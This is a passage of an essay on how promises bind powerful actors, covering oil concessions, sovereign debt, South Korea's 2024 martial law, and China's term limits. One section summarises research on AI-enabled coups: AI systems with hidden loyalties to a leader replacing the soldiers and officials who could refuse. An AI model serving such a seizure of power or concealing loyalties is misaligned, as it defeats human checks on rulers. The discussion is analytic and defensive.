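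Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, date the end of this arrangement to 1967. Military interventions by the three powers then fell from about 2.4 a year to 1, and expropriations across all industries rose from about 15 a year to 40. The wave of expropriations began several years before the 1973 oil embargo, so high prices cannot fully explain it.

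Some companies stayed, and the way they arranged their investments is the best evidence that future dealings can replace force. A company that builds everything at once gives the government the most to seize at the start. It can do better by starting small, expanding later, and leaving most of the government's tax income for the later years. At every date, the government then has more to gain from continuing the deal than from seizing the company's assets. Economists call this backloading, and it works much like Schelling's example of donors who pay the Red Cross in small instalments.

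In the model that Paltseva and colleagues use, the government honours the contract in a given year if δV ≥ (1 − e)G. Here G is the profit it could seize that year, V is the value to it of the relationship from the next year on, δ is the discount factor, and e is the probability that someone will enforce the contract if the government tries to break it. If a foreign navy would enforce the contract four times in five, δV has to be at least a fifth of G, but if no one would enforce it, δV has to be at least as large as G.

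To see whether companies behaved this way, they examined 7,450 oil and gas fields that began producing between 1960 and 1999. They measured how many years each field took to produce two thirds of its output over its first 35 years. After the late 1960s, American, British and French companies took two to four years longer to reach that point in countries with few checks on the ruler, but not in countries with strong institutions. Companies from other rich countries, which had no military protection to lose, did not change either, because they had been delaying all along. When American troops arrived in parts of the Middle East after the Iranian Revolution of 1979, delays there shrank.

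The last result makes it hard to attribute the delays to something else that happened around 1967. The cost of the delays is much less certain. In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, a brief on an earlier version from 2022, the same economists estimated it at about 120 million dollars a year for the average country. The 2026 paper, which is still a working draft and covers more companies, puts it above a billion.

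Governments still came out ahead on the draft's figures, because their share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points. The companies had to pay for a promise they could no longer enforce. It seems likely that, in general, when a strong actor keeps its word only for the sake of future benefits, the weaker party has to keep supplying them, and the strong actor can demand more as its alternatives improve.

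Still, self-enforcement often worked. The 2022 brief cites Kobrin's finding that even during the peak years, 1960 to 1976, governments expropriated less than 5 per cent of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries. The brief attributes this partly to backloading. The rate must also be low partly because companies that distrusted a government never invested.

### The borrower who opens a bank account

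Lending seems to be the easiest case for such promises, since a government that defaults will want to borrow again. Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* argues that lenders forgive a default if both sides understood from the start that the circumstances would excuse it, but would cut off a government that simply repudiated its debts. In the paper's account, governments never repudiate, because continued access to loans is worth more to them than the money they would save by not repaying.

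Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, replied that a small country's reputation for repayment cannot support any lending. They argued that even if lenders refuse a defaulter new loans forever, foreign banks will still accept its deposits.

Suppose a country's income alternates between 80 in bad years and 122 in good ones, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in each good year, so it can spend 100 every year. Now suppose that in one good year it deposits the 22 abroad instead of repaying it. By the next year, a bad one, the deposit has grown to 24.2. The country withdraws 20, spends 100 as before and has 4.2 left over. It deposits another 22 in every good year after that. It never needs to borrow again, and it is permanently better off than when it was repaying its debts.

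In terms of the earlier formula, the bank account has raised P above R, so the country will not repay, however patient it is. Lenders can work this out and will not lend. In a 1988 working paper, Bulow and Rogoff proved that the result also holds when income is uncertain and the country can buy insurance that it pays for in advance. They concluded that loans to poor countries must rest on creditors' power to do direct harm, such as seizing the country's foreign assets or obstructing its trade. A country can borrow no more than the value of the harm its creditors could do. They cited historical studies in which a country's access to credit depended on its trade and output and apparently not on its record of repayment.

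One weakness is that the defaulting country has to trust the bank that holds its deposit. If the bank could keep the deposit without penalty, the country would need its lenders again. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the bank's own country will make the bank repay it. So their borrower can do without a reputation only because an outside enforcer makes everyone it deals with keep their promises.

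Other economists have replied that governments have many relationships besides those with their lenders. If a default convinces trading partners or allies that the government's word is worthless, the government may lose things that no deposit can replace. Fear of that loss can support large loans even if no creditor can seize anything. Bulow and Rogoff had already accepted that a country might repay to avoid a trade war, but they insisted that it could then borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it. Both sides think a government repays only to protect something it cannot easily get elsewhere. Their main disagreement, which algebra can't settle, is about how far distrust spreads from one kind of promise to another.

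How much a government loses by seizing an oil company's field also depends on whether other companies take the seizure as a warning and stay away. Bulow and Rogoff observe that if lenders compete, a defaulter loses only the cost of switching to a new one. Likewise, if a rival company is willing to run the seized field, the government loses only the cost of switching.

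## South Korea's martial law decree of December 2024

A constitution can bind a ruler if his soldiers, police and officials would all stop obeying him when he breaks it, because he cannot replace them as quickly as he can often replace a lender or an oil company. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, but too few people carried out his orders for it to hold.

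### The night of 3 to 4 December

Yoon, a conservative, had spent his presidency in conflict with a National Assembly that the liberal opposition controlled. At 10.27 p.m. he went on television, accused the opposition of anti-state activities and declared martial law, which no South Korean leader had done since the military dictatorship in 1980.

Yoon's ministers had the first chance to stop him, because the constitution requires the Cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 Cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration. Several later testified that he just told them what he had decided. He invited nine others too late or not at all. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*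 reports that the Supreme Court has since found that the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have constrained him.

At about 11 p.m. the army's chief of staff, acting as martial law commander, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control. But under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members, 151 of 300, ask him to, so lawmakers knew what they had to do without discussing it. Some got in before police closed the Assembly's gates, and others climbed the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his climb. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles.

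Shortly before midnight, special forces soldiers landed in the National Assembly's grounds by helicopter. After 12:30 a.m. they broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Kwak Jong-geun, the general who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because there was not yet a quorum. Kwak said he thought the order was unlawful and did not carry it out. Yoon denies giving it. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, testified that he also received an order to remove lawmakers, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

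At 1.02 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Soldiers soon began to leave and nobody died, but Yoon waited more than three hours before he and his Cabinet lifted the decree at about 4.30.

### Yoon's removal and the trials

Once the danger to the Assembly had passed, most of Yoon's party went back to protecting him. On 7 December its members boycotted an impeachment vote, so only 195 lawmakers took part, five short of the 200 votes needed. A week later enough of them had changed their minds that the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. In April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. They attributed the Assembly's quick vote against martial law to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

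Yoon's guards also stopped obeying him. On 3 January 2025, about 200 of them blocked investigators who came to his residence with a warrant. When the investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside and the investigators detained him. The table lists his three main criminal cases as *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) described them in early December 2026.

| Case | Sentence | Position |
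|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 30 years | Appeal verdict due 4 December 2026 |
| Obstructing his arrest, and related offences | 7 years | Final since 9 July 2026 |

At the close of Yoon's insurrection appeal, prosecutors again asked for the death penalty. Yoon replied that he had meant only to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

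Prosecutors have indicted 75 people over the decree, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Trial courts sentenced the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years in prison and five senior commanders to between 9 and 18 years, and acquitted 15 defendants. No insurrection conviction is final yet. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the decree was unconstitutional and unlawful. It also held that a person commits insurrection only if they were at least willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order, not merely aware that it might happen.

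The next president's subordinates will probably consider these prison sentences when deciding whether to obey. A general who has seen his predecessors sentenced to up to 18 years has a strong reason to refuse. The Supreme Court's test is fairer to defendants, but it makes obedience safer for a junior officer who can say he never wanted the constitution overthrown. Cho, the colonel who said he held back reinforcements, now faces insurrection charges. If a court convicts him, officers may conclude that refusing halfway through does not protect them.

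### Why a ruler can exploit one group at a time

That night, South Koreans faced a problem that the political scientist Barry Weingast had described a generation earlier. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler respects limits only if it is in his interest, which requires that enough citizens would act together against him when he crosses those limits. Citizens find it hard to act together because a ruler seldom harms all of them equally.

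Weingast's game has one ruler, called the sovereign, and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler either respects everyone's rights or violates them, and each group then decides whether to resist. He loses power only if both resist. For illustration, suppose the ruler can take 4 from group B, a group loses 1 by resisting, and the ruler loses 10 if he is removed. If he takes nothing and nobody resists, everyone gets 0.

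| After the ruler takes 4 from B | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Only B resists | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Only A resists | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Both resist | −10 | −1 | −1 |

Group A has lost nothing and would be 1 worse off if it resisted, whatever B does, so it stays passive. B expects this and stays passive too, since resisting alone would turn its loss of 4 into a loss of 5. The ruler keeps the 4, although the two groups together could have brought him down. He can make A more reluctant to resist by giving it a share.

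A has a reason to help B if A may be the next victim. Suppose that if A abandons B this year, B will never help A, and the ruler will take 4 from A every year from then on. By the same reasoning as in the oil contracts, A should give up 1 now to help B if its discount factor is at least 0.2. Even a very impatient group would meet that threshold. But if A expects the ruler to turn on it in only one year out of twenty, the threshold rises to about 0.83. A ruler who wants to exploit B should therefore convince A that A is safe.

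Yoon threatened both parties instead of just one, banning all political activity and ordering the arrest of both parties' leaders. In the game, when a ruler takes 4 from each group, both would gain from resisting together, but neither wants to resist alone. With the same numbers, A should resist if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that B will too. The eighteen lawmakers from Yoon's party who voted to lift martial law did so while soldiers were in the building and their party leader was on the arrest list. The impeachment vote three days later threatened only Yoon and his party, and nearly all of the party's lawmakers stayed away. This is roughly what the game implies, though it can't explain why 90 of the party's 108 lawmakers also missed the first vote.

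### What a clear rule adds

Even groups that want to resist together have to agree on what counts as a violation. If A thinks the ruler has gone too far but suspects that B will see it as ordinary politics, A may sensibly do nothing. Weingast argues that a constitution helps by drawing a line that both groups recognise, so that each can expect the other to react when the ruler crosses it. The line can work as a focal point even if each group would have preferred to draw it elsewhere. Article 77 was unusually good for this purpose. People could dispute whether the country faced a national emergency, but anyone watching television could count the 151 votes needed to demand an end to martial law.

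In *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), the philosopher Russell Hardin argues that a constitution is closer to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, and that it is a mistake to think of it as a contract. A contract needs an enforcer because each party would like to cheat. With a driving rule, each person does better by following it once others do, and getting everyone to switch would be very hard. This would explain how a constitution can last without an enforcer above it, and why it can bind people who never agreed to it. The analogy is weakest for the ruler, because a president who closes parliament may gain a great deal if everyone else keeps obeying, whereas no driver gains by being the only one on the wrong side of the road.

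James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) applies the idea to elections. Each citizen sees how the government has treated her but doesn't know how many others are as dissatisfied, so even a very unpopular ruler may face no revolt. An election makes everyone's judgment public on a date known in advance. If a ruler cancels the vote or ignores the result, all citizens learn this at once and know that the others have too. This is their signal to rebel, and a ruler who expects a rebellion would rather hold the election and perhaps lose it. The signal is much weaker if he can rig the count secretly. Closing a parliament by force is as public as cancelling an election, and Yoon announced martial law on live television.

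Both accounts answer Hobbes's regress, in which anyone who judges the sovereign needs a judge in turn. The ruler's own subjects can punish him, provided they react to the same event. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), which Weingast co-wrote, criticises social scientists who equate law with a stable government able to enforce its rules. Under that definition, any rule Yoon could get the army to enforce on 3 December would have been law in South Korea.

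### Whether obedient soldiers would have saved the decree

The resolution passed with 39 votes to spare, so the Assembly could not have lifted martial law that night if soldiers had kept out or removed 40 of the 190 lawmakers. Armed special forces could probably have done this if they had arrived an hour earlier or used their weapons, since the people blocking them had only furniture and fire extinguishers. The Constitutional Court's remark about half-hearted soldiers also supports this.

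South Korean soldiers had obeyed orders in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country, closed the Assembly and arrested opposition leaders. People in Gwangju rose against him. Paratroopers killed many of them and retook the city within ten days, while most of the country stayed quiet, and Chun held power until 1988. In the terms of the game, brutal and obedient soldiers increase a group's loss from resisting alone. If that loss is 20 instead of 1, and the ruler is harming both groups, A should resist only if it is about 87 per cent sure that B will join in.

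With obedient troops, the decree would probably have stayed in force through the night. Strikes, a market panic or pressure from the United States might still have ended it later, but that would have taken longer, and people might well have died. Chun's success also helped make the soldiers of 2024 less obedient, because a court convicted him of mutiny and treason in 1996, and every South Korean officer knows that the country now condemns the killings in Gwangju.

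The soldiers' obedience, however, was connected to what the lawmakers and the crowd did. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so each watches for signs of what the others will do. Soldiers at the Assembly could see the crowd staying and lawmakers from the president's own party going in to vote against him. Kwak and Cho might have acted differently in front of an empty building, and the lawmakers might have stayed at home if they had expected the soldiers to shoot.

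### Peru in 1992

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Peru's constitution was clearer than South Korea's about what should happen next. Under Article 82, nobody owed obedience to a usurping government, and the people had a right to rise up to defend the constitutional order, but almost nobody did. Fujimori had secured the army's support beforehand, and about four in five Peruvians approved, since they blamed the parties in Congress for years of economic collapse and guerrilla war. Members of Congress met in private and swore in the vice-president as head of state, but few people took notice. Foreign pressure made Fujimori hold elections for a new assembly that November, but he stayed in power until 2000.

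Peru's experience shows that a clear rule is not enough if most people are glad to see the ruler break it. It also supports the common complaint that coordination theories explain compliance only after the fact. The game in which both groups suffer has two stable outcomes, resistance and submission, and the payoffs do not determine which will occur. A theorist can say that the constitution coordinated people if they resist, or that coordination failed if they submit, so the theory fits both results equally well and does not predict either.

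An explanation based on what people expect of one another can predict events only if those expectations are known in advance. South Korea provides a little evidence of this kind. At his confirmation hearing in September 2024, Kim Yong-hyun dismissed talk of martial law as out of date and asked who would accept it and whether the army would even follow such an order. He was denying that he planned it, so his answer proves little about what he believed. But he must have thought his audience would find the answer plausible, and three months later it turned out to be largely correct.

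Peru offers a partial test, because in December 2022 another president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in much the same way. The armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him the same day. Peruvians disliked that Congress too, so contempt for the legislature cannot explain the difference. Castillo, however, was himself unpopular and had not won over the army. In both Seoul and Lima, the position of the armed forces would have predicted the outcome better than the wording of the constitution.

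Shared expectations can also weaken. In the first polls after Yoon's decree, 71 per cent of South Koreans called it an insurrection. *韩国戒严风波两年后* (Pan 2026) reports a Gallup Korea survey from late November 2026 in which the figure had fallen to 57 per cent, with 31 per cent disagreeing. A majority still calls the decree an insurrection, but if a future president tried the same thing, each citizen would have somewhat less reason to expect others to protest.

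### Replacing the people who can refuse

In every version of this theory, the ruler needs people who are able to refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Anyone trying to seize power by force has always had to recruit soldiers and officials, who have often stopped the attempt by refusing. AI systems that could fight, gather intelligence and run a government would let a head of state, or the head of an AI company, do without them. The three researchers are most concerned about systems built to be loyal to an institution's leader, systems with loyalties that others cannot detect, and exclusive access by a small group to the most capable systems.

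In the game, this changes the bottom row of the table. If the ruler no longer needs anyone's obedience, he keeps the 4 even when both groups resist, and each group that resists loses its 1 without stopping him. It then makes no difference how clear the constitution is or how sure the groups are of each other, because citizens can't stop the violation even if they all recognise it at the same moment.

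A ruler who relied on AI systems would also not have to sound out ministers who might object or tell others. In March 2024, over dinner, Yoon told his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, and his intelligence chief that he meant to declare martial law soon. Both opposed it. Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim, and by September opposition politicians were publicly warning of a martial law plan.

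The first objection is that machines are still some way from replacing soldiers in a coup. Soldiers were needed to land at the Assembly, break its windows and carry out its members, and a government that wanted machines to do this would need a great many reliable robots. Davidson and his colleagues write about much more capable systems and armed forces that have already automated much of their work. They do not claim that today's systems could carry out a coup alone. If reaching that point takes decades, other safeguards may have time to develop.

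A second objection is that people would have to build, fund and deploy such a force, and could refuse at each step. They could, but they would have to refuse much earlier than Kwak and Cho did, and over something far less obvious. Buying one more batch of drones, or giving a president's office direct control of a military system, may be lawful and even sensible. No single purchase is a clear signal to everyone at once that it is time to resist. Legislators could set a limit in advance, for example by forbidding any one official to command automated forces alone, but they would have to do so while the government still depended on enough people for the rule to matter.

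Other people would have AI systems too, and a parliament or a rival company might use them to detect a plot or defend itself. This is a good reply to the general claim that AI favours whoever wants to seize power, but it is weaker against the case that worries Davidson and his colleagues, where one group is well ahead and denies everyone else the best systems. They recommend spreading access to powerful systems, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and training them to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally. That training would give the machines the power to refuse, but only for as long as the ruler could not retrain them.

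## China's presidential term limit, 1982 to 2018

China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. Anyone could count the terms, just as South Koreans could count the votes needed to end martial law, but Chinese citizens had no way to make a president leave. If anyone could hold him to the limit, it was his own allies, the few dozen people at the top of the Communist Party.

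### The limit and its removal

Mao Zedong led the party until he died in 1976, and his colleagues could not stop the campaigns in which millions of people died and many of those colleagues lost their posts. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became the most powerful leader about two years later. In a speech in August 1980, he criticised a system that gave one person too much power and let officials stay in office for life. The new constitution of 1982 then limited presidential terms. JURIST's *China parliament votes to scrap presidential term limits* (2018) translates Article 79 as saying that the president and vice president "shall not serve more than two consecutive terms". Similar limits applied to the premier and the chief justice.

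On 25 February 2018 the party published a proposal to delete those words, among a long list of other amendments. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted two weeks later, with 2,958 delegates in favour, 2 against, 3 abstentions and 1 invalid ballot, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ends presidential term limits*. Xi Jinping, whose second term as president was due to end in 2023, cast the first vote while censors were still trying to suppress an unusual burst of online criticism, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China officially scraps presidential term limits* (2018). The vote reveals little about what the delegates thought because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi Jinping can now rule China for as long as he wants* (2018) notes, the Congress had not rejected a party decision in its 64 years. Xi began his third term as party leader in October 2022 and as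 president in March 2023.

The presidency is the weakest of Xi's three main posts, however. *Weekly Review 2018/11* (2018), from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that in practice the presidency goes to the party's general secretary, who also commands the armed forces. The party and military posts never had a fixed term limit. The party's 1982 charter ruled out lifelong posts but did not set a number of years. Deng never held the presidency, and Liu Shaoqi, who was head of state when Mao turned on him in the 1960s, died in detention. If Xi had obeyed Article 79, he could have given the presidency to someone else in 2023 and kept control of the party and the army.

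This is a good reason not to treat the 2018 vote as the moment when Xi became free to stay. But if the limit had been worthless, he would have had little reason to remove it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, observe that the Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause without amending it. They think term limits are different because a breach is so easy to see. Removing the limit also took away the date by which ambitious officials could expect a successor. With that date in place, they would probably have begun to look for other patrons as 2023 approached.

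### Who could have enforced it

By the 2000s the party had also developed broader succession norms, under which a leader would serve about ten years, members of the top committee would retire at 68, and the party would promote an heir well in advance. These norms were not law, and they had a short record. The first two presidents under the 1982 constitution served only one term each, so only Jiang Zemin, who left the presidency in 2003, and Hu Jintao, who left in 2013, had reached the term limit. Jiang kept command of the army until 2004. He had not freely chosen his successor, since Deng had picked Hu about ten years earlier.

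Chinese courts cannot strike down a constitutional amendment, and the legislature does what the party decides. Senior party figures with their own following in the army had been the ones to remove leaders. Between 1980 and 1981 they eased out Hua Guofeng, who had held the top posts in the party, the government and the military at once. They removed two more party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

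The last two removals are weak evidence that allies could bind a ruler, because Deng, whom nobody removed, was more powerful than either man and was in effect dismissing subordinates. Hua's removal is better evidence, though he had been in charge for only a few years and never had Mao's authority. By 2018 Deng and most of his generation were dead, and Xi had used an anti-corruption campaign to imprison powerful rivals. In autumn 2017 the party had also expelled Sun Zhengcai, whom many had seen as a possible successor.

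Deng and his colleagues also wrote the limit for whoever would be president later, so it was never quite a ruler's promise about himself. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes term limits as precommitments by which a political community restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader. In China, Deng and his colleagues relied on future party leaders to apply the limit to one of their own.

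### A ruler and his captains

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks when a ruler's allies can hold him to his promises. A leader needs active supporters to win power. Once he has power, he can enjoy it without most of them, so he is tempted to withhold the rewards he promised. If they expect this, they won't support him.

In the model, the ruler collects revenue R every year. Challengers arrive at random, on average L times a year, so if L is 0.2 he faces one about every five years. To beat a challenger he needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains. His chance of winning, p, rises with the number of his captains and falls with the number of the challenger's. Everyone discounts future payoffs at a rate d. The oil contracts used a discount factor instead; a d of 0.05 corresponds to a factor of about 0.95. Each battle costs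 a captain c, and he keeps being paid only if his side wins, so he will fight only if he expects to be paid at least c(d + L)/p a year.

How much the ruler can credibly promise depends on what the captains can do if he cheats one of them. If they never communicate, the cheated captain leaves, but the others don't find out and keep fighting for the ruler. Myerson calls such a ruler absolute. If the captains meet regularly at a court, even one captain's unexpected absence can warn the others. A weak court can only withhold support when the next challenger comes, while a strong court can depose the ruler at once.

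Suppose a ruler with a weak court pays his captains a share x of his revenue. If he keeps paying, his position is worth (1 − x)R/(d + L − pL), where the pL reflects his chance of surviving each challenge. If he stops paying, he keeps all of R until the next challenger arrives and then loses, because nobody fights for him. That is worth R/(d + L). He prefers to keep his promise only if

x ≤ pL/(d + L).

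This is the most that anyone should believe when he promises them a share.

In Myerson's example, R is 90, c is 5, d is 0.05 and L is 0.2. A contender's odds of winning rise somewhat more than proportionally with his number of captains. When every contender can have a strong court and choose how many captains to recruit, each recruits 30. Rivals are then evenly matched, so p is one half and each captain needs 2.5 a year. The ruler pays his 30 captains a total of 75 a year and keeps 15.

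If one contender has only a weak court and the others still bring 30 captains, the formula limits what he can credibly promise to 40 per cent of his revenue, or 36, but 30 captains would cost him 75. After victory, his position would be worth 100 to him if he kept paying them and 360 if he cheated them. Recruiting a different number would not help, because keeping his word would be worth at most about 109. Nobody believes him, so he recruits no one and loses. A strong court prevents this because cheating would then leave him with nothing. Before he wins power, a leader therefore gains by giving his captains the ability to depose him, much as a corporation gains by letting others sue it.

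Myerson argues that how much a court demands from a ruler it can depose depends on what the captains expect of one another. If they insist on equal shares, they form an oligarchy and admit fewer people, since each newcomer takes a full share. In the same example, such oligarchies would have only 18 members each, and a monarch with 30 captains would outnumber any one of them.

### A ruler who expects no challenger

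The formula implies that a weak court becomes less able to bind the ruler as outside challenges become rarer. The table uses Myerson's values for revenue, the cost of fighting and the discount rate, but sets p at 1, so that a ruler is certain to win if his captains support him. This is the most favourable case for a weak court.

| Challenges per year (L) | Average wait | Largest share he can credibly promise | Lowest pay per captain | Most captains he can retain |
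|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 50% | 0.50 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 17% | 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 200 years | 9% | 0.28 | 29 |
| 0 | never | 0% | – | 0 |

The share falls in every row because a ruler who expects no challenger for two centuries has little to fear from captains who will not fight the next challenger. This is the simplest form of the power shift problem.

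The number of captains, by contrast, rises from 57 to 90 before it declines, because captains who seldom have to fight will accept lower pay, and for a while this saves the ruler more than the shrinking share costs him. Fewer challenges always mean that loyal supporters together can count on less of the revenue, but not always that there are fewer of them.

In the model, a strong court can bind a ruler even if he has no outside rivals, because the cap applies only to a weak court. If the court can depose him today, he has a reason to pay his captains even if no challenger will ever come. Myerson assumes that a general loss of confidence would produce a new challenger at once. Where L is zero, that challenger has to come from the court, so it matters whether anyone there could take over. In October 2017, five months before the vote on the term limit, the party chose a new top committee that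 contained no obvious successor to Xi.

China's leaders had faced no serious armed rival inside the country for decades, so party officials could not have held Xi to the limit by threatening to withhold support in a civil war. They needed the power to remove him. The model probably understates their influence, however. Myerson assumes that a ruler can govern between battles without the people who put him in power, because the public obeys whomever it recognises as ruler. But a general secretary needs officials every day to collect taxes and carry out policy. If they could all stop work at once, even a weak court could hurt him before any challenger appeared, although he could replace many of them one at a time.

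Even a strong court protects only what its members care about. According to Myerson, a leader obeys a written constitution if his supporters would react to a violation as if he had cheated one of them. This is more likely if he has always claimed to obey the constitution, because breaking it would then shock them. Xi had the constitution amended by the proper procedure, so his allies had no violation to react to. Many of them also owed him their careers and could expect to do better if he stayed. Those who had hoped to succeed him lost the most, and he had already removed some of them.

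### How rulers outgrow their allies

Myerson treats a ruler like Stalin, who terrorised his own court, as an exception. He argues that such a tyrant's early supporters must have made a mistake, because they would never have helped him to power if they had foreseen his reign. The model does not cover how a ruler who starts with a strong court could lose it, since the type of court never changes.

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models that change. A dictator shares power with a coalition of allies but can use his position to take more of it from them. They may deter him by threatening a coup, but a coup is dangerous and they see only part of what he is doing. For example, they may not know whether he chose a new army commander for loyalty or for ability. If they let enough of these steps pass, he becomes too strong for them to threaten. Svolik calls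 this an established dictatorship, as opposed to a contested one, where the allies can still remove him.

A numerical example shows why a dictator's allies may wait too long to remove him. Suppose they gain 10 by removing a dictator who is seizing more power, gain nothing by removing one who isn't, and lose 30 if their coup fails. If a coup has a 90 per cent chance of success, they should act when they think it at least one third likely that he is seizing more power. If the chance falls to 80 per cent, they should act only when they are at least three quarters sure. Below 75 per cent, they should not act even if they are certain. A dictator who takes each step while his allies still have reasonable doubts can therefore push the chance below 75 per cent before they are sure enough to act. Xi's anti-corruption campaign fits this pattern well, because some of the officials it removed were plainly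 corrupt and all of them were people he might have wanted to remove anyway.

In most dictatorships, the threat from allies is real. In Svolik's later data on dictators in power between 1946 and 2008, roughly two thirds lost office by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years, while the longest-serving stayed for nearly fifty. One would expect this pattern if most rulers fall while their allies can still remove them and a few become too strong to remove. It does not show that fear of a coup makes rulers keep their promises, since plotters who want a dictator's job may depose him even if he has kept every promise.

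For her book *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), the political scientist Anne Meng, who worked with Versteeg on term limits, collected data on 46 African countries between 1960 and 2010 to study which constraints on leaders survive. Leaders who came to power weak were more likely to share real authority with their allies, for example by letting one run the defence ministry or by naming a constitutional successor. Strong leaders did not need to. She argues that such arrangements last if they give allies resources of their own, because the allies can then resist when the leader grows stronger and wants his power back. A ruling party or parliament that exists only on paper gives them no such resources. Meng has also found that most dictators' ruling parties lose power once their founding leader dies or leaves, so China's party, which has kept power for half a century since Mao's death, is unusual.

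In Cameroon, naming a successor created a rival strong enough to beat the president who chose him, but it did not restrain that rival. In 1979 President Ahmadou Ahidjo made the prime minister, Paul Biya, his constitutional successor. Ahidjo resigned in 1982 but stayed on as party leader and tried to keep control. Biya, who now had the powers of the presidency, drove him into exile. Biya had the presidential term limit removed in 2008 and was still president more than forty years after taking office.

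In Meng's account, whether a ruler can be bound depends heavily on how strong he was at the start. This weakens the case that the strongest actor will bind itself, because the leaders who give their allies real power tend to be those too weak to refuse. It also makes cause and effect hard to separate. A leader who shares power because he is weak might have respected limits for the same reason, even without appointing a strong defence minister.

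### How often presidents evade term limits

Versteeg and colleagues studied every country that had a presidential term limit at some point after 2000. They identified 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's final permitted term was due to end, and 60 attempts to get around the limit. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay in office, as did about half of those outside the strongest democracies.

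| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, although leaders had done so nine times in earlier periods. China's 2018 amendment used the most common method. Xi is not in the table because the data end in August 2018, when he could still have left in 2023. He would now count as another success.

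Courts rarely enforced term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, but no other national court succeeded in blocking an attempt. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. Protesters burned the parliament buildings in Paraguay and Burkina Faso, and presidents did worst where parties, unions, students and clergy joined forces against them. An amendment gives such a coalition something to organise against, because it takes time and is visible in advance. In China, censorship and a two-week gap between the proposal and the vote gave opponents very little chance to organise.

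The success rate of two in three makes term limits look weaker than they are, because presidents who expect to fail mostly do not try to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not pursued it because he knew it would never work. Versteeg and colleagues rightly do not count his case as an attempt, but it is one of the clearest examples of a limit that worked. Other presidents may have left willingly, as George Washington did, and the figures cannot show how many were deterred and how many chose to go.

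The data also can't show whether presidents stay past their limits because the limits are weak or because the presidents are powerful. A president who can get three quarters of parliament to amend the constitution might have stayed even if the limit had been harder to change. China offers a rough comparison, because the 2018 amendments kept the two-term limit on the premier. Li Keqiang left that office after two terms in March 2023, at the same session of the Congress that gave Xi a third term as president.

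## The United States and the trade rules it helped to write

No group of countries can depose the strongest state the way a ruler's allies can depose him. If it accepts limits by treaty and later abandons them, other countries can only withdraw cooperation or retaliate. The United States was in this position in 1945, when its European rivals were exhausted. Over the next few years it led in setting up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, all of which put some limits on what it could do.

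### Why a winner might limit itself

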